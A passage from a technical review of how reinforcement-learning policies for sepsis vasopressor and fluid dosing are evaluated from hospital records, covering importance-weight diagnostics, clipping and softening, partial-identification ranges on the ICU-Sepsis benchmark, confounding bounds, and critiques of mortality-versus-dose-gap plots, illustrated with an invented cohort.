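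Spear and colleagues conclude that existing sepsis studies either have a high risk of bias or are too complex for the available checks to show otherwise. The evidence supports leaving both possibilities open, because the training set also had fewer balanced windows when they reduced it to the size of the test set. A shortage of patients therefore explains at least part of the failure. In either case, a 12-window estimate goes far beyond what the check can support, and even the three-window vasopressor course above is longer than the two windows that passed on the test patients.

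A team also has to run the check on the original weights. Spear and colleagues found that two common ways of stabilising weights, capping them and dividing them by their sum, made balance appear to hold throughout the stay because they left hardly any weighting in place. With capping, every patient's weight reaches the cap after enough windows, so all patients count equally and the weighted comparison becomes the unweighted one. Dividing by the sum has much the same effect when only one or two patients share a treatment sequence.

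### Clipping and softening

Clipping replaces any weight or ratio above a chosen limit with that limit. This reduces variance by giving less influence to patients who received rare treatments, but the estimated value of a vasopressor policy depends on those patients. If clinicians start norepinephrine in 1% of patients in some state and the policy always starts it, the correct ratio is 100. With a limit of 20, patients in that state count for a fifth of what they should. The estimate then mostly reflects states where the policy does what clinicians already do.

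Pei and colleagues clipped the 47% of ratios that fell outside the range from 1/20 to 20. Nearly all of these must have been below 1/20, because the ratios should average about 1, so no more than about 5% can exceed 20. So in nearly half of the windows, clinicians gave a treatment that the policy would choose less than a twentieth as often as they did. Removing the limits changed the doubly robust estimate only from 0.881 to 0.877, which is reassuring about the limits but doesn't make up for the tiny effective sample size. A team that clips should report the share of ratios it clipped at each end and repeat the estimate with a looser limit.

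Softening changes the policy instead of the weights. One way is to mix it with the behaviour policy:

$$\pi_\lambda(a\mid s)=(1-\lambda)\,\mu(a\mid s)+\lambda\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

For example, at the first decision for the 400 patients, clinicians start a vasopressor 5% of the time and the policy always does. With $\lambda=0.1$, the softened policy starts a vasopressor in 14.5% of patients. The 20 patients who received the drug each have a weight of 2.9, the other 380 each have a weight of 0.9, and the effective sample size rises from 20 to 336.

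The estimate now describes the softened policy, not the original one. For a single decision, the softened policy's value is exactly $(1-\lambda)V(\mu)+\lambda V(\pi)$. With $\lambda=0.1$, its advantage over the clinicians is a tenth of the original policy's advantage, and the uncertainty about that advantage is also a tenth as large. The records still contain the same 20 treated patients, so the team has learned nothing more about whether starting the drug helps.

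Softening a policy can still be justified. Gottesman and colleagues point out that a clinician might choose between several recommended treatments, and a policy with several possible treatments describes this use better than one that dictates a single dose. In that case, the team should recommend the softened policy as well as evaluate it.

For the hospital in Beijing, Pei and colleagues chose the amount of softening by rule. In validation patients, the effective sample size had to stay above a tenth of the number of patients in every window, and no patient could hold more than a tenth of the weight. They also limited the treatments to five vasopressor levels. These changes spread the weight much more evenly across patients, but random treatment then scored 0.330, the same as the clinicians. Once softening has brought the policies this close to ordinary care, evaluators can no longer distinguish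 good dosing from random dosing.

A team can check an evaluation method with little effort by running it on policies that ought to do badly. *Position* (2024), which calls for a reassessment of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The results varied considerably with the evaluation method and the definition of the reward, and random policies sometimes beat the learned ones. If random dosing or no treatment scores as well as the policy a team wants to promote, the team should distrust the evaluation.

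Some teams also simulate patients with a model learned from the records. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which describes a sepsis system built around such a model, argues that agreement between simulation and importance weighting is stronger evidence than either alone. Agreement is somewhat stronger evidence, but both methods use the same hospital's records, so they can agree and both be wrong about early norepinephrine.

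### Reporting the vasopressor patients separately

The effective sample size for the whole test set can be large even when little is known about vasopressors. Suppose the invented cohort's test set has 2,000 patients. For 1,600 of them, the policy does exactly what clinicians do, so each has a weight of 1. The other 400 are the patients from the example above, to whom the policy would give a vasopressor for three windows.

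| Patients (invented cohort) | Number | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% interval for mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy agrees with clinicians | 1,600 | 1,600 | ±2 points |
| Policy would give a vasopressor for three windows | 400 | 13 | ±25 points |
| Everyone | 2,000 | 282 | ±5 points |

The policy differs from ordinary care only in the 400 patients, so any benefit or harm has to come from them, and 13 patients provide all of the evidence. Including the 1,600 patients whose treatment would not change makes the estimate look more reliable than it is, with an interval of ±5 points and an overall figure of 282, which would pass the minimum of 200 that Tang and colleagues used to select policies.

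The team should define the group by what the policy would recommend when the patient enters the state. If it selects only patients who received a vasopressor, it loses the untreated patients needed to measure how often clinicians disagreed with the policy, and the group shrinks from 400 patients to the 20 who started the drug. The team should also separate advice to start a vasopressor from advice to continue one, because a policy that mostly continues existing infusions can have many matching patients overall but almost none who match its advice to start the drug.

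For each group, a useful report gives the number of distinct patients with a non-zero weight, the effective sample size, the average weight before normalising and the largest share of the total weight from any one patient. In the 400-patient example, these would be 13, 13, about 1 and 8%. In the state where clinicians never gave norepinephrine, the first two figures would both be a reassuring 400, and only the average weight of 0.5 would indicate the problem. The report should therefore also include how many times clinicians gave the recommended treatment in that state, which is zero.

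## Giving a range of values when treatments are missing from the records

When no patient in some state received the treatment a policy would give, a team can still calculate the lowest and highest policy values consistent with the records. Statisticians call this partial identification. The width of the range shows how much the policy's value depends on the missing treatment.

In one state in the invented cohort, none of the 400 held-out patients received a vasopressor, and 20% died. The policy would start norepinephrine in half of them. At the observed death rate, the half treated as usual adds 10 percentage points to the policy's mortality. The norepinephrine half could add from 0 points, if everyone survived, to 50, if everyone died. The policy's mortality therefore lies between 10% and 60%. Weighted importance sampling estimated it at 20%, give or take 4 points.

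*DOLCE* (2025), a paper on off-policy evaluation, traces ranges of this kind to work by the economist Charles Manski in 1990. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of weighting methods, warns against blaming the method for a wide range, such as one spanning 50 points. When the records lack a treatment the policy would choose, a range is the correct answer, and a single number requires an added assumption.

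Over a whole stay, the width of the range depends on the share of patients who would get at least one unsupported treatment. If a policy gives such a treatment in 2% of windows, independently of other windows, about 22% of patients will have had at least one after 12 windows ($1-0.98^{12}$). The range for survival is then about 22 percentage points wide.

### Two ways to fill the gaps in ICU-Sepsis

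The ICU-Sepsis benchmark normally gives an unsupported treatment (one with 20 or fewer records in a state) the average effect of the supported ones. The software can instead treat every unsupported treatment as fatal.

Survival scores 1 and death scores 0, so a policy's value is its patients' chance of survival. A policy that picks among the 25 treatments at random scores 0.78 under the averaging rule, about the same as the clinicians, but only 0.01 under the death rule.

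The first score is so high because the averaging rule never applies the unsupported treatment. Choudhary and colleagues explain that choosing an unsupported treatment has the same effect as choosing at random among the supported ones, all of which clinicians gave fairly often. They rejected the death rule for their benchmark because it invents outcomes, and because learning algorithms could raise their scores quickly just by avoiding unsupported treatments. The averaging rule is sensible for comparing algorithms, but if a policy starts norepinephrine where the benchmark doesn't support it, the policy's score is based on patients who received other treatments.

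Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, applied the death rule while training a policy on simulated sepsis patients and confirmed that the policy never chose a treatment missing from the data. Not every rare dose is fatal, but Alif and colleagues showed in November 2026 that the two rules together give limits on a policy's true value.

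### The limits and the assumption behind the upper one

Write $V_{\text{death}}(\pi)$ and $V_{\text{avg}}(\pi)$ for a policy's value under the two rules, and $p_\pi$ for the chance that a patient gets at least one unsupported treatment during the stay. The true value $V(\pi)$ then satisfies

$$V_{\text{death}}(\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi)\;\le\;V_{\text{death}}(\pi)+p_\pi .$$

These limits need no assumption about the rare treatments. The death rule counts every patient who gets one as dead, so the truth can't be worse. At best, all of those patients survive, which adds $p_\pi$. (If rewards run from −100 to 100, the added term is $200\,p_\pi$.)

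The averaging rule gives a lower upper limit, $V(\pi)\le V_{\text{avg}}(\pi)$, if the rare treatments have no hidden benefit. Let $M(s)$ be the supported treatments in state $s$, $T^*$ the true transition probabilities, and $U(s')$ the chance of survival from state $s'$ onwards under the policy and the averaging rule. The assumption is that for every unsupported treatment $a$ the policy might give,

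$$\sum_{s'}T^*(s'\mid s,a)\,U(s')\;\le\;\frac{1}{|M(s)|}\sum_{b\in M(s)}\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,b)\,U(s').$$

The assumption is that giving an unsupported treatment once and then following the policy is no better, on average, than giving a supported treatment chosen at random. The proof compares the true dynamics with the averaged ones, which differ only where the policy gives an unsupported treatment. Under the assumption, replacing the true effect with the average doesn't lower survival at any of those points, so it can't lower the policy's overall value.

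The assumption holds, for example, if a rare dose works like the usual treatments but carries some extra risk of death. Alif and colleagues could produce every value between those the two rules give by varying that extra risk from 0 to 100%, so the range can't be narrowed without another assumption.

These are the results for five policies on ICU-Sepsis:

| Policy | Patients given an unsupported treatment | Lowest value | Highest value, no hidden benefit | Highest value, no assumption |
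|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only supported treatments | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, supported treatments only | 0% | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, unrestricted | 13.3% | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Clinicians | 47.6% | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random choice | 98.9% | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

In the third row, the relative threshold in batch-constrained Q-learning allows some treatments with 20 records or fewer. These make up 3.4% of the policy's decisions but affect 13.3 of every 100 patients. Another 70.5 survive without ever receiving an unsupported treatment, so overall survival is between 70.5%, if all of the 13.3 die, and 83.8%, if they all live. Under the averaging rule, about 9.7 of the 13.3 (73%) survive, which gives a total of 80.2%.

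The range in the clinicians' row runs from 42% to 89%, even though hospital records show that about 77% of these patients survived. The range is wide because the benchmark discards the recorded outcomes of rare treatments. A team with the original records should use the recorded survival rate for the clinicians and keep the range for the new policy. For a pair with 15 records, the team may also prefer to give a wide sampling interval instead of treating the outcome as completely unknown.

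### How much hidden benefit would overturn a comparison

Alif and colleagues count one policy as better than another only if the first policy's lowest value is above the second's highest. If the second policy's highest value comes from the averaging rule, the comparison depends on the no-hidden-benefit assumption for that policy. The comparison needs no assumption about the first policy's rare treatments, because that policy's lowest value is calculated as if those treatments were fatal.

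The breakdown value measures how far the assumption can fail before the comparison does. Let $E(\pi)=V_{\text{death}}(\pi)+p_\pi-V_{\text{avg}}(\pi)$, the most that rare treatments could add above the averaging rule. The breakdown value is the largest $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 for which

$$V_{\text{death}}(\pi_1)>V_{\text{avg}}(\pi_2)+\kappa\,E(\pi_2).$$

A value near 0 means that a slight hidden benefit would overturn the comparison. At 1, no hidden benefit could.

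For example, the restricted version of batch-constrained Q-learning scores 0.8034, and the unrestricted version scores at most 0.8015 without hidden benefit, so the restricted version leads by only 0.0019. The rare treatments could add up to 0.037 to the unrestricted version's score, which makes the breakdown value $0.0019/0.037$, or about 0.05. If survival among the patients who received an unsupported treatment were 74% instead of 73%, the comparison would no longer hold. The best supported policy scores 0.875, which beats the unrestricted version's highest possible score of 0.838 with no assumption about hidden benefit.

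To see how often such comparisons hold on ICU-Sepsis, Alif and colleagues trained 50 policies on each of 50 simulated datasets. They could rank 72.9% of all pairs, but most of those pairs used only supported treatments, so the filling rule made no difference. Among pairs in which at least one policy used an unsupported treatment, these are the shares they could rank:

| Hidden benefit allowed (share of the maximum) | Pairs ranked |
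|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| 10% | 24.9% |
| 25% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| Any amount | 6.6% |

Half of the rankings that needed the assumption had breakdown values of 0.09 or less. A published ranking that uses only the averaging rule would therefore depend largely on that rule when policies use rare treatments.

### Why the assumption is doubtful for vasopressors

Some treatment choices are rare because clinicians have good reason to avoid them. For example, they hardly ever withhold treatment from a patient in severe shock, and it is reasonable to assume that withholding it has no hidden benefit. But early norepinephrine is rare in mildly hypotensive patients because of a convention with very little evidence behind it, so we can infer little from its rarity about whether it would help them.

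In the invented state with 400 patients, the assumption means that mortality on norepinephrine is at least 20%, which is the mortality under usual care. This narrows the policy's range from 10–60% to 20–60%. It rules out every outcome in which the policy has lower mortality than usual care, although the records contain no evidence against those outcomes. A team can't use this assumption to test whether clinicians underuse vasopressors, because it amounts to assuming that they don't.

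The condition is also stricter than its name suggests, because it uses the plain average of the supported treatments. If three supported treatments in a state lead to 85%, 80% and 60% survival, the average is 75%. A rare vasopressor dose with 78% survival would violate the condition, even though two of the supported treatments have higher survival.

The method also makes it easy to show that a policy with rare vasopressor doses is worse than another, because the assumption caps the policy's value. Showing that it is better is very hard, because its lowest value assumes that every patient who gets a rare dose dies. If the policy gives unsupported vasopressors to 10% of patients and clinicians' mortality is 20%, mortality among the other 90% would have to be below about 11% to show that the policy is better. This is a reasonable standard for a safety claim, but failing to meet it is not evidence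 that the vasopressors are harmful.

### Testing the ranges on simulated patients

Alif and colleagues tested the method on Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, where they could calculate every policy's true value. Each simulated patient has a heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and glucose level, and one in five has diabetes, which makes glucose less stable. At each step, a physician can give or withhold each of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation, so there are eight possible combinations. Patients die if at least three of the four measurements are abnormal at once. They go home when all four are normal and treatment has stopped. The reward is −1 for death and +1 for discharge.

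The researchers generated datasets of 2,000 or 10,000 hospital stays and marked a treatment as supported in a state if it appeared there at least 5 or 20 times. They then trained 50 policies on each dataset. First they used the exact effects of the supported treatments, so that only the effects of the unsupported ones were unknown. The method ranked 152,237 pairs and got none wrong. The theorem ruled out an error for 110,330 of these. Only the other 41,907, which depended on the no-hidden-benefit assumption, could have been ranked wrongly.

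In one setting especially relevant to sepsis, the simulated physicians almost never gave vasopressors, although vasopressors could help. In one dataset, the best possible policy had a value of 0.437, while the best policy limited to supported treatments had a value of 0.320. Unsupported treatments could therefore add value that the records did not show, but the method still made no mistakes with exact data.

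The upper limit failed for 5.5% of the policies that used unsupported treatments in this setting, compared with at most 0.6% in the other five settings. The rankings remained accurate, probably because few of the tested policies gave vasopressors where they helped most. A policy designed to correct the underuse of vasopressors would be a harder test.

A second experiment used randomly generated decision problems with no medical content. In two of its settings, the researchers made the rare actions better than the common ones. Of the 3,459 rankings that depended on the assumption, 2,342 (68%) were wrong. Only 3% of rankings with a breakdown value above 0.5 were wrong, so the value did identify the unreliable ones. All the rankings that needed no assumption were correct.

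### Errors that the ranges leave out

Real records don't give the exact effects of supported treatments. When Alif and colleagues estimated those effects from the simulated stays, 10.6% of the rankings on the sepsis simulator were wrong. With the physicians who rarely gave vasopressors, 12.7% of the rankings were wrong.

Most of these errors occurred when both policies used only supported treatments. In those comparisons, 14.4% of the rankings were wrong, against 2.7% when one of the two policies used unsupported treatments. The range for a policy limited to supported treatments is a single number, so even a tiny difference in estimated value counts as a win. With 2,000 stays and a threshold of 5, five methods had higher estimated values than a sixth in 89 comparisons (averaging 0.444 to 0.453, against 0.440), but the sixth had the higher true value in all 89.

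The ICU-Sepsis benchmark shows a similar effect. When Choudhary and colleagues lowered the number of records a treatment needs to count as supported from 20 to 5, the best policy's survival rate rose from 88% to 96%, compared with 77% in the hospital data. They suspected that the policy was exploiting rare treatments that had happened to turn out well. But those treatments count as supported under the lower threshold, so the method above would give the policy a range of 96% to 96%.

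A team can widen the ranges by resampling patients and recalculating both ends. Alif and colleagues tried this with ten resamples per dataset. In the setting with too few vasopressors, wrong rankings fell from 12.7% to 3.3%, but the share of pairs they could rank fell from 70.8% to 46.7%. They also tried a stricter method that guarantees 95% coverage. On the sepsis simulator, its ranges spanned 94% of all possible values, and they could not rank any pairs.

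Merging different patients into one state causes another kind of error. When the researchers removed diabetes from the recorded state but let the simulated physicians see it, 43.7% of the rankings were wrong, up from 7.5%. Removing glucose as well lowered the error rate to 9.8%, so the error depends on which variables are missing as well as how many.

Oberst and Sontag had already shown how this can mislead an evaluation. They learned a policy from 1,000 simulated patients, with diabetes and glucose hidden. The policy scored higher than the physicians under both importance sampling and a model of the patients, although it was worse. In the data, patients whose other three measurements were normal usually went home once treatment stopped. The policy therefore stopped treatment in such patients, including some with dangerously low glucose. Neither filling rule would reveal this mistake, because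 stopping treatment was well supported in the data.

### Assuming that similar patients or doses have similar outcomes

Between assuming nothing and assuming no hidden benefit, a team can assume that outcomes change gradually. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, do this for patients. If two patients receive the same treatment, their expected outcomes can differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them. Let $m(x)$ be mortality on norepinephrine for patients with characteristics $x$, and let $x_j$ stand for the kinds of patients clinicians did treat with it. Then

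$$\max_j\bigl[\hat m(x_j)-L\,d(x,x_j)\bigr]\;\le\;m(x)\;\le\;\min_j\bigl[\hat m(x_j)+L\,d(x,x_j)\bigr].$$

Suppose patients with a mean arterial pressure of 58 mm Hg had 30% mortality on norepinephrine, and nobody with a higher pressure received it. If mortality on norepinephrine changes by at most 2 percentage points per mm Hg, it would be between 20% and 40% at 63 mm Hg, and between 6% and 54% at 70 mm Hg. The range widens as patients become less like those who received the drug, and the regression in the previous section did not reflect this growing uncertainty.

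The result depends on $L$, so Khan and colleagues recommend trying several values. The data can show that $L$ is too small, if outcomes among treated patients already vary faster than it allows, but not that it's large enough for untreated patients. The team also has to choose how to measure the distance between patients. If norepinephrine harms patients who have had too little fluid, two patients with the same blood pressure can have very different outcomes, so the distance should include the fluid given so far. The method covers a single decision, and a policy for a whole stay would need these limits at every time window.

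Other researchers, including Manski, apply the idea to treatments instead of patients, assuming that similar doses have similar effects. In the state where nobody received norepinephrine, the nearest recorded dose is zero, with 20% mortality. If each 0.01 µg/kg/min changes mortality by at most 1 percentage point, mortality would be between 15% and 25% at a dose of 0.05, and between 0% and 50% at a dose of 0.30. The assumption is more believable between two doses of a running infusion than between no drug and a small dose, because clinicians who start a vasopressor may also give less fluid or watch the patient more closely, so mortality could change abruptly when the drug is started.

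### Ranges for hidden confounding

A different kind of range deals with reasons for treatment that the database doesn't record. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, limit how strongly a hidden factor $u$, such as mottled skin, could have affected the clinicians' choice:

$$\frac1\Lambda\;\le\;\frac{\mu(a\mid s,u)\,/\,[1-\mu(a\mid s,u)]}{\mu(a\mid s)\,/\,[1-\mu(a\mid s)]}\;\le\;\Lambda .$$

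With $\Lambda=1$, no hidden factor affects treatment, while with $\Lambda=3$, a hidden factor can triple the odds of treatment or cut them to a third. If clinicians start norepinephrine in 5% of patients in a given state, the true probability for a particular patient could then be anywhere from 1.7% to 13.6%.

The range is widest for rare treatments. Suppose 5% of patients received norepinephrine and 30% of them died, while the other 95% received only fluid and 20% of them died. With $\Lambda=3$, the formulas of Bruns-Smith and Zhou give a range of 11–74% for mortality if everyone received norepinephrine, but only 19–22% if everyone received fluid. The fluid group contains nearly all the patients, so it cannot differ much from the whole. The norepinephrine group is small, and clinicians may have selected it very carefully, so it could differ much more.

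To choose $\Lambda$, a team can remove one recorded variable at a time and see how much the predicted odds of treatment change. If removing lactate changes them by a factor of at most 3, the team might set $\Lambda = 3$, arguing that no hidden factor is more influential than lactate. That argument rests on clinical judgement, and bedside signs of shock could well be more influential. The method does not account for hidden factors that persist through the stay, such as frailty, unless the recorded state reflects them.

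These ranges are calculated from the outcomes of patients who received the drug, allowing for how unrepresentative those patients might be. If nobody received the drug, there are no outcomes to use, so these ranges can't replace the ones for missing treatments. Evaluating a vasopressor policy often requires both, because the limits from the two filling rules assume that the recorded effects of supported treatments are correct and so don't account for confounding.

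### Reporting a range

Alif and colleagues recommend publishing both ends of the range, the chance of an unsupported treatment and the upper limit without assumptions for every policy, along with the counts behind them. For a policy learned from hospital records, a team could proceed as follows:

1. Set the minimum count before looking at the results, and list the treatments the policy would give that fall below it.
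2. Calculate the share of patients who would receive at least one of them during their stay.
3. Report the lowest and highest values with no assumption about those treatments.
4. Add narrower ranges one assumption at a time. For each comparison that depends on no hidden benefit, give the breakdown value.
5. Resample the patients to widen both ends for sampling error, then repeat the analysis with a different clustering of patients into states.
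6. Report the range for hidden confounding separately, with the reason for choosing $\Lambda$.

Suppose the test set of the invented cohort has 2,000 patients. The policy differs from the clinicians only in the state described above, where it would give norepinephrine at 0.05 µg/kg/min to 200 patients who didn't receive it. For simplicity, assume that mortality under the clinicians' care was 20% in every group.

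| Assumption about norepinephrine in the 200 patients | Policy's mortality |
|---|---|
| None | 18–28% |
| None, with sampling error added | about 16–30% |
| No hidden benefit | 20–28% |
| At most 1 point of mortality per 0.01 µg/kg/min | 19.5–20.5% |

All four ranges use the same patients, so the last is the narrowest only because its assumption is the strongest. The team can also state the break-even point, which is that the policy improves on ordinary care only if fewer than 20% of these 200 patients would die on norepinephrine. Clinicians can discuss whether that is plausible more easily than they can judge a breakdown value.

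## Comparing patients who were and were not treated as the policy advised

Many sepsis papers support a learned policy with a graph of mortality against the gap between the dose clinicians gave and the dose the policy advised. Mortality is usually lowest where the gap is zero. But a policy that never gives a vasopressor can produce nearly the same graph, so this pattern is weak evidence that patients do best when clinicians give the dose the policy advised.

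### How researchers make the plot

For patient $i$ in window $t$, the gap is

$$g_{it}=d^{\text{given}}_{it}-d^{\text{advised}}_{it},$$

where $d$ is the dose of one treatment. Researchers group windows with similar gaps and work out what share of each group belongs to patients who died.

In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) drew such plots for two neural-network policies learned from 17,898 MIMIC-III patients. They took the low mortality at a gap of zero as a sign that the policies were valid. But in one plot, for the policy with the better estimated value, mortality fell as the fluid gap grew, and the researchers concluded that this policy was weaker at dosing fluids.

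Later that year, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) plotted mortality separately by severity, using the SOFA organ failure score. For scores of 5 to 15, mortality was lowest when the dose given matched the policy's, but this was not true for scores above 15. The paper attributed the exception to the small number of very sick patients and advised against relying on the policy for them. But the pattern would also disappear in the sickest patients if it came from mixing mild and severe cases.

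For the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues averaged the gap over each patient's whole record before plotting it. They also reported that vasopressor doses were very close to the advised dose (within 0.02 µg/kg/min or 10%, whichever was smaller) 58% of the time, compared with 36% for fluids.

The 58% figure for vasopressors appears to come mostly from windows in which clinicians gave no vasopressor and the policy advised none. Clinicians gave a vasopressor 17% of the time and the policy advised one 30% of the time, so at least 53% of windows were of this kind. If the 58% includes those windows, patients received a vasopressor at about the advised dose in at most 5% of windows.

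Researchers still made this argument after it was criticized in 2018 and 2019. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that mortality was mostly lower when clinicians' treatment was close to what the model recommended.

### Why opposite policies can both look good

In the invented cohort, a policy that never gives a vasopressor agrees with clinicians about vasopressors in 114,000 of 120,000 windows (95%), and throughout 8,000 of 10,000 stays (80%). Of those 8,000 patients, 6,000 were less sick than the patients who received norepinephrine. They had a mean arterial pressure of 60 mm Hg or more, and 20% died. The other 2,000 had lower pressures but received no vasopressor, and 40% died. Among the 2,000 patients who received norepinephrine, all of whom had low pressure, 35% died.

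We can compare the policy that never gives norepinephrine with one that gives it to everyone whose pressure is below 60. For simplicity, we count a patient as treated if they received the drug at any point in the stay.

| Policy (invented cohort) | Mortality, treated as advised | Mortality, not treated as advised | Low pressure only, treated as advised | Low pressure only, not treated as advised |
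|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never give norepinephrine | 25% | 35% | 40% | 35% |
| Give it if pressure is below 60 | 24% | 40% | 35% | 40% |

The two policies give opposite advice for every patient with low pressure, yet under both, the patients treated as advised did better overall. This happens because both policies agree with the clinicians about the 6,000 more stable patients. Among patients with low pressure, those treated as advised did better only under the second policy. That policy is in fact the better one for this group if its treated and untreated patients were otherwise alike.

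The size of the gap between the dose given and the dose advised adds to the problem. For a policy that never advises a vasopressor, the gap is the dose given, so large gaps occur only in patients who received large doses, who are usually the sickest. A policy that does advise vasopressors can also have large gaps where patients received much less than advised, but only where it advises a large dose. If it advises large doses for the sickest patients, mortality will be high both among patients who received much more than advised and among those who received much less.

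Mortality can be lowest at the advised dose even when the drug has no effect. Suppose 900 mildly ill patients have 10% mortality and 300 severely ill patients have 40%, whatever dose they get. The policy advises no vasopressor for the first group and 0.3 µg/kg/min for the second. Clinicians give the mildly ill patients nothing, and give 0, 0.3 and 0.6 µg/kg/min to 100 severely ill patients each. At a gap of zero between the given and advised doses, there are 1,000 patients, of whom 130 died (13%). At gaps of −0.3 and +0.3, mortality is 40%, so the plot has a V shape with its lowest point at the advised dose.

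Gottesman and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They plotted mortality against the gap for a policy learned from MIMIC-III and got the usual U shape for both treatments. They then drew the same plots for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. Both policies also gave U shapes, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

Gottesman and colleagues traced part of the similarity to the dose levels. Because a few patients receive very large doses, the typical doses in all but the highest level are tiny on the scale of the graph. If a patient received 1 µg/kg/min, the gap between the received and advised doses is 1 under the no-treatment policy and 0.85 under a policy that advises 0.15, so the patient appears near the right-hand edge either way. The learned policy's curve therefore nearly matches the no-treatment curve, except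 for patients for whom it advises the highest level. Equal-width dose levels would reduce this effect, but nearly all the records would fall into the lowest few, leaving very little data on the sickest patients. Gottesman and colleagues recommend avoiding these plots.

### The 2019 dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, made a similar objection to the AI Clinician's plots. A patient who got 800 mL more fluid than the policy advised may have been sicker to begin with. The plots also don't account for other illnesses or how soon the patient received antibiotics.

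They also noticed that the fluid curves differed between the two databases. In MIMIC-III, mortality nearly doubled among patients who got much less fluid than advised. In the larger database, patients who got up to 1.2 litres less than advised died no more often. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the MIMIC-III test set had only 3,417 patients, against 80,257 in the other database, so its curve was noisy and had few points at the extremes. They added that nobody knows whether giving less fluid is harmful. Both points are fair, but they also weaken the case for the policy, because if the rise in MIMIC-III is mostly noise, it isn't evidence that the advised amount was right.

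In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also conceded a flaw that the critics had not raised. The plot used each patient's average gap, so a patient who got a litre more fluid than advised and later a litre less counted as a perfect match. Averaging can also hide a delay in starting vasopressors. Suppose the policy advises 0.4 µg/kg/min in a patient's first three windows and none in the next three, but clinicians give none in the first three and 0.4 in the next three. The average gap is zero, although the clinicians started the drug twelve hours later than advised. Komorowski and colleagues redrew the plots with the total of the absolute gaps, which they said gave "a different picture". Absolute gaps cannot cancel out, but only patients who received or were advised a vasopressor can have a vasopressor gap, so the sickest patients still have the largest gaps.

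A second argument was about the no-treatment policy, which had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy in most of the 500 versions of the model. Jeter and colleagues thought this result alone showed that something was wrong. Komorowski and colleagues blamed importance weighting, which scores the no-treatment policy only on untreated patients, who were healthier. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same problem. Komorowski's group argued that the AI Clinician's score couldn't have this bias, because the system would then have recommended no treatment for most patients.

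The first part of the reply is correct, but the second doesn't follow. The researchers used weighting only to compare and test finished policies, so the weighting could favour healthier patients without making the policy withhold treatment.

Jeter and colleagues also objected that nearly two-thirds of the patients never received a vasopressor and so did not need the AI Clinician. They tried to reproduce the system using 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues answered that this reasoning holds only if clinicians gave a vasopressor to everyone who needed one, and that deciding when to start a treatment is among the hardest decisions in medicine. They were right to keep the patients who received no vasopressor. But when a policy and a clinician both withhold a vasopressor from a stable patient, their agreement is weak evidence that the policy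 would start one at the right time.

### Reporting agreement where it matters

A team can avoid this problem without excluding any patients by reporting agreement separately for windows where clinicians gave a vasopressor and windows where the policy advises one. In the table below, agreement means that clinicians gave a vasopressor when the policy advises one, or gave none when it advises none, regardless of dose. The learned policy advises a vasopressor in 12,000 windows, and clinicians gave one in 3,000 of those.

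| Policy (invented cohort) | Agreement in all windows | Where clinicians gave a vasopressor | Where the policy advises one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never give a vasopressor | 95% | 0% | – |
| Random choice among 25 treatments | 23% | 80% | 5% |
| Clinicians' most common treatment in each state | 96% | 47% | 70% |
| Learned policy | 90% | 50% | 25% |

The learned policy's overall agreement of 90% is not reassuring, because never giving the drug reaches 95%. The middle column can also mislead, because the random policy advises a vasopressor 80% of the time and therefore matches most of the clinicians' vasopressor decisions by chance. The last column is the most informative for a policy that would expand vasopressor use. Clinicians withheld the drug in 9,000 of the 12,000 windows where the learned policy advises it, so any benefit from starting more vasopressors would have to come from those 9,000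 windows.

Here too, the team should count starts separately. If clinicians were continuing a vasopressor in 2,400 of the 3,000 matching windows, they started one as the policy advised in only 600. The team should also report how often the dose matched.

The policy that copies the clinicians' most common treatment is a useful baseline because it contains no new medical advice. If patients treated as the learned policy advised do no better than patients given the most common treatment, the comparison gives no reason to prefer the learned policy.

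### Adjusting for severity at the time of the decision

Comparing mortality between patients who did and didn't get the advised treatment is fair only if they were equally sick when the clinician decided. If the decision was whether to start norepinephrine, the patients compared should not yet have been on a vasopressor and should have had similar blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and fluid received so far. Any adjustment for how sick they were should use only measurements taken before the drug started.

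In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) divided the records of 7,956 MIMIC-III patients into one-hour windows, but ended a window early whenever a clinician gave a treatment, to keep out measurements taken afterward. For example, if norepinephrine started at 2 hours 45 minutes, readings after that time went into the next window. Lu and colleagues note that this step is rare in reinforcement learning.

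They also tested whether the patient's state should include earlier treatment, which most previous sepsis studies had left out. For vasopressors it should, because a blood pressure of 65 mm Hg means something different in a patient already on a high dose.

Even careful adjustment can't correct for unrecorded reasons for treatment. It also can't show how the 6,000 stabler patients in the invented cohort would have done on norepinephrine, because none of them received it.

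### A regression on disagreement

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) replaced the plot with a regression to compare policies trained on different rewards. For one reward, a language model scored each patient's course from 1 to 5 using the discharge summary, and a second model learned the reward from those scores. The other rewards used survival alone, survival combined with organ failure and lactate, or an early-warning score based mainly on vital signs. The researchers couldn't compare the policies' estimated values directly because each reward has its own scale.

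Instead, they measured how far each patient's care was from each policy. With $f$ for fluid and $v$ for vasopressor, the distance in one window is

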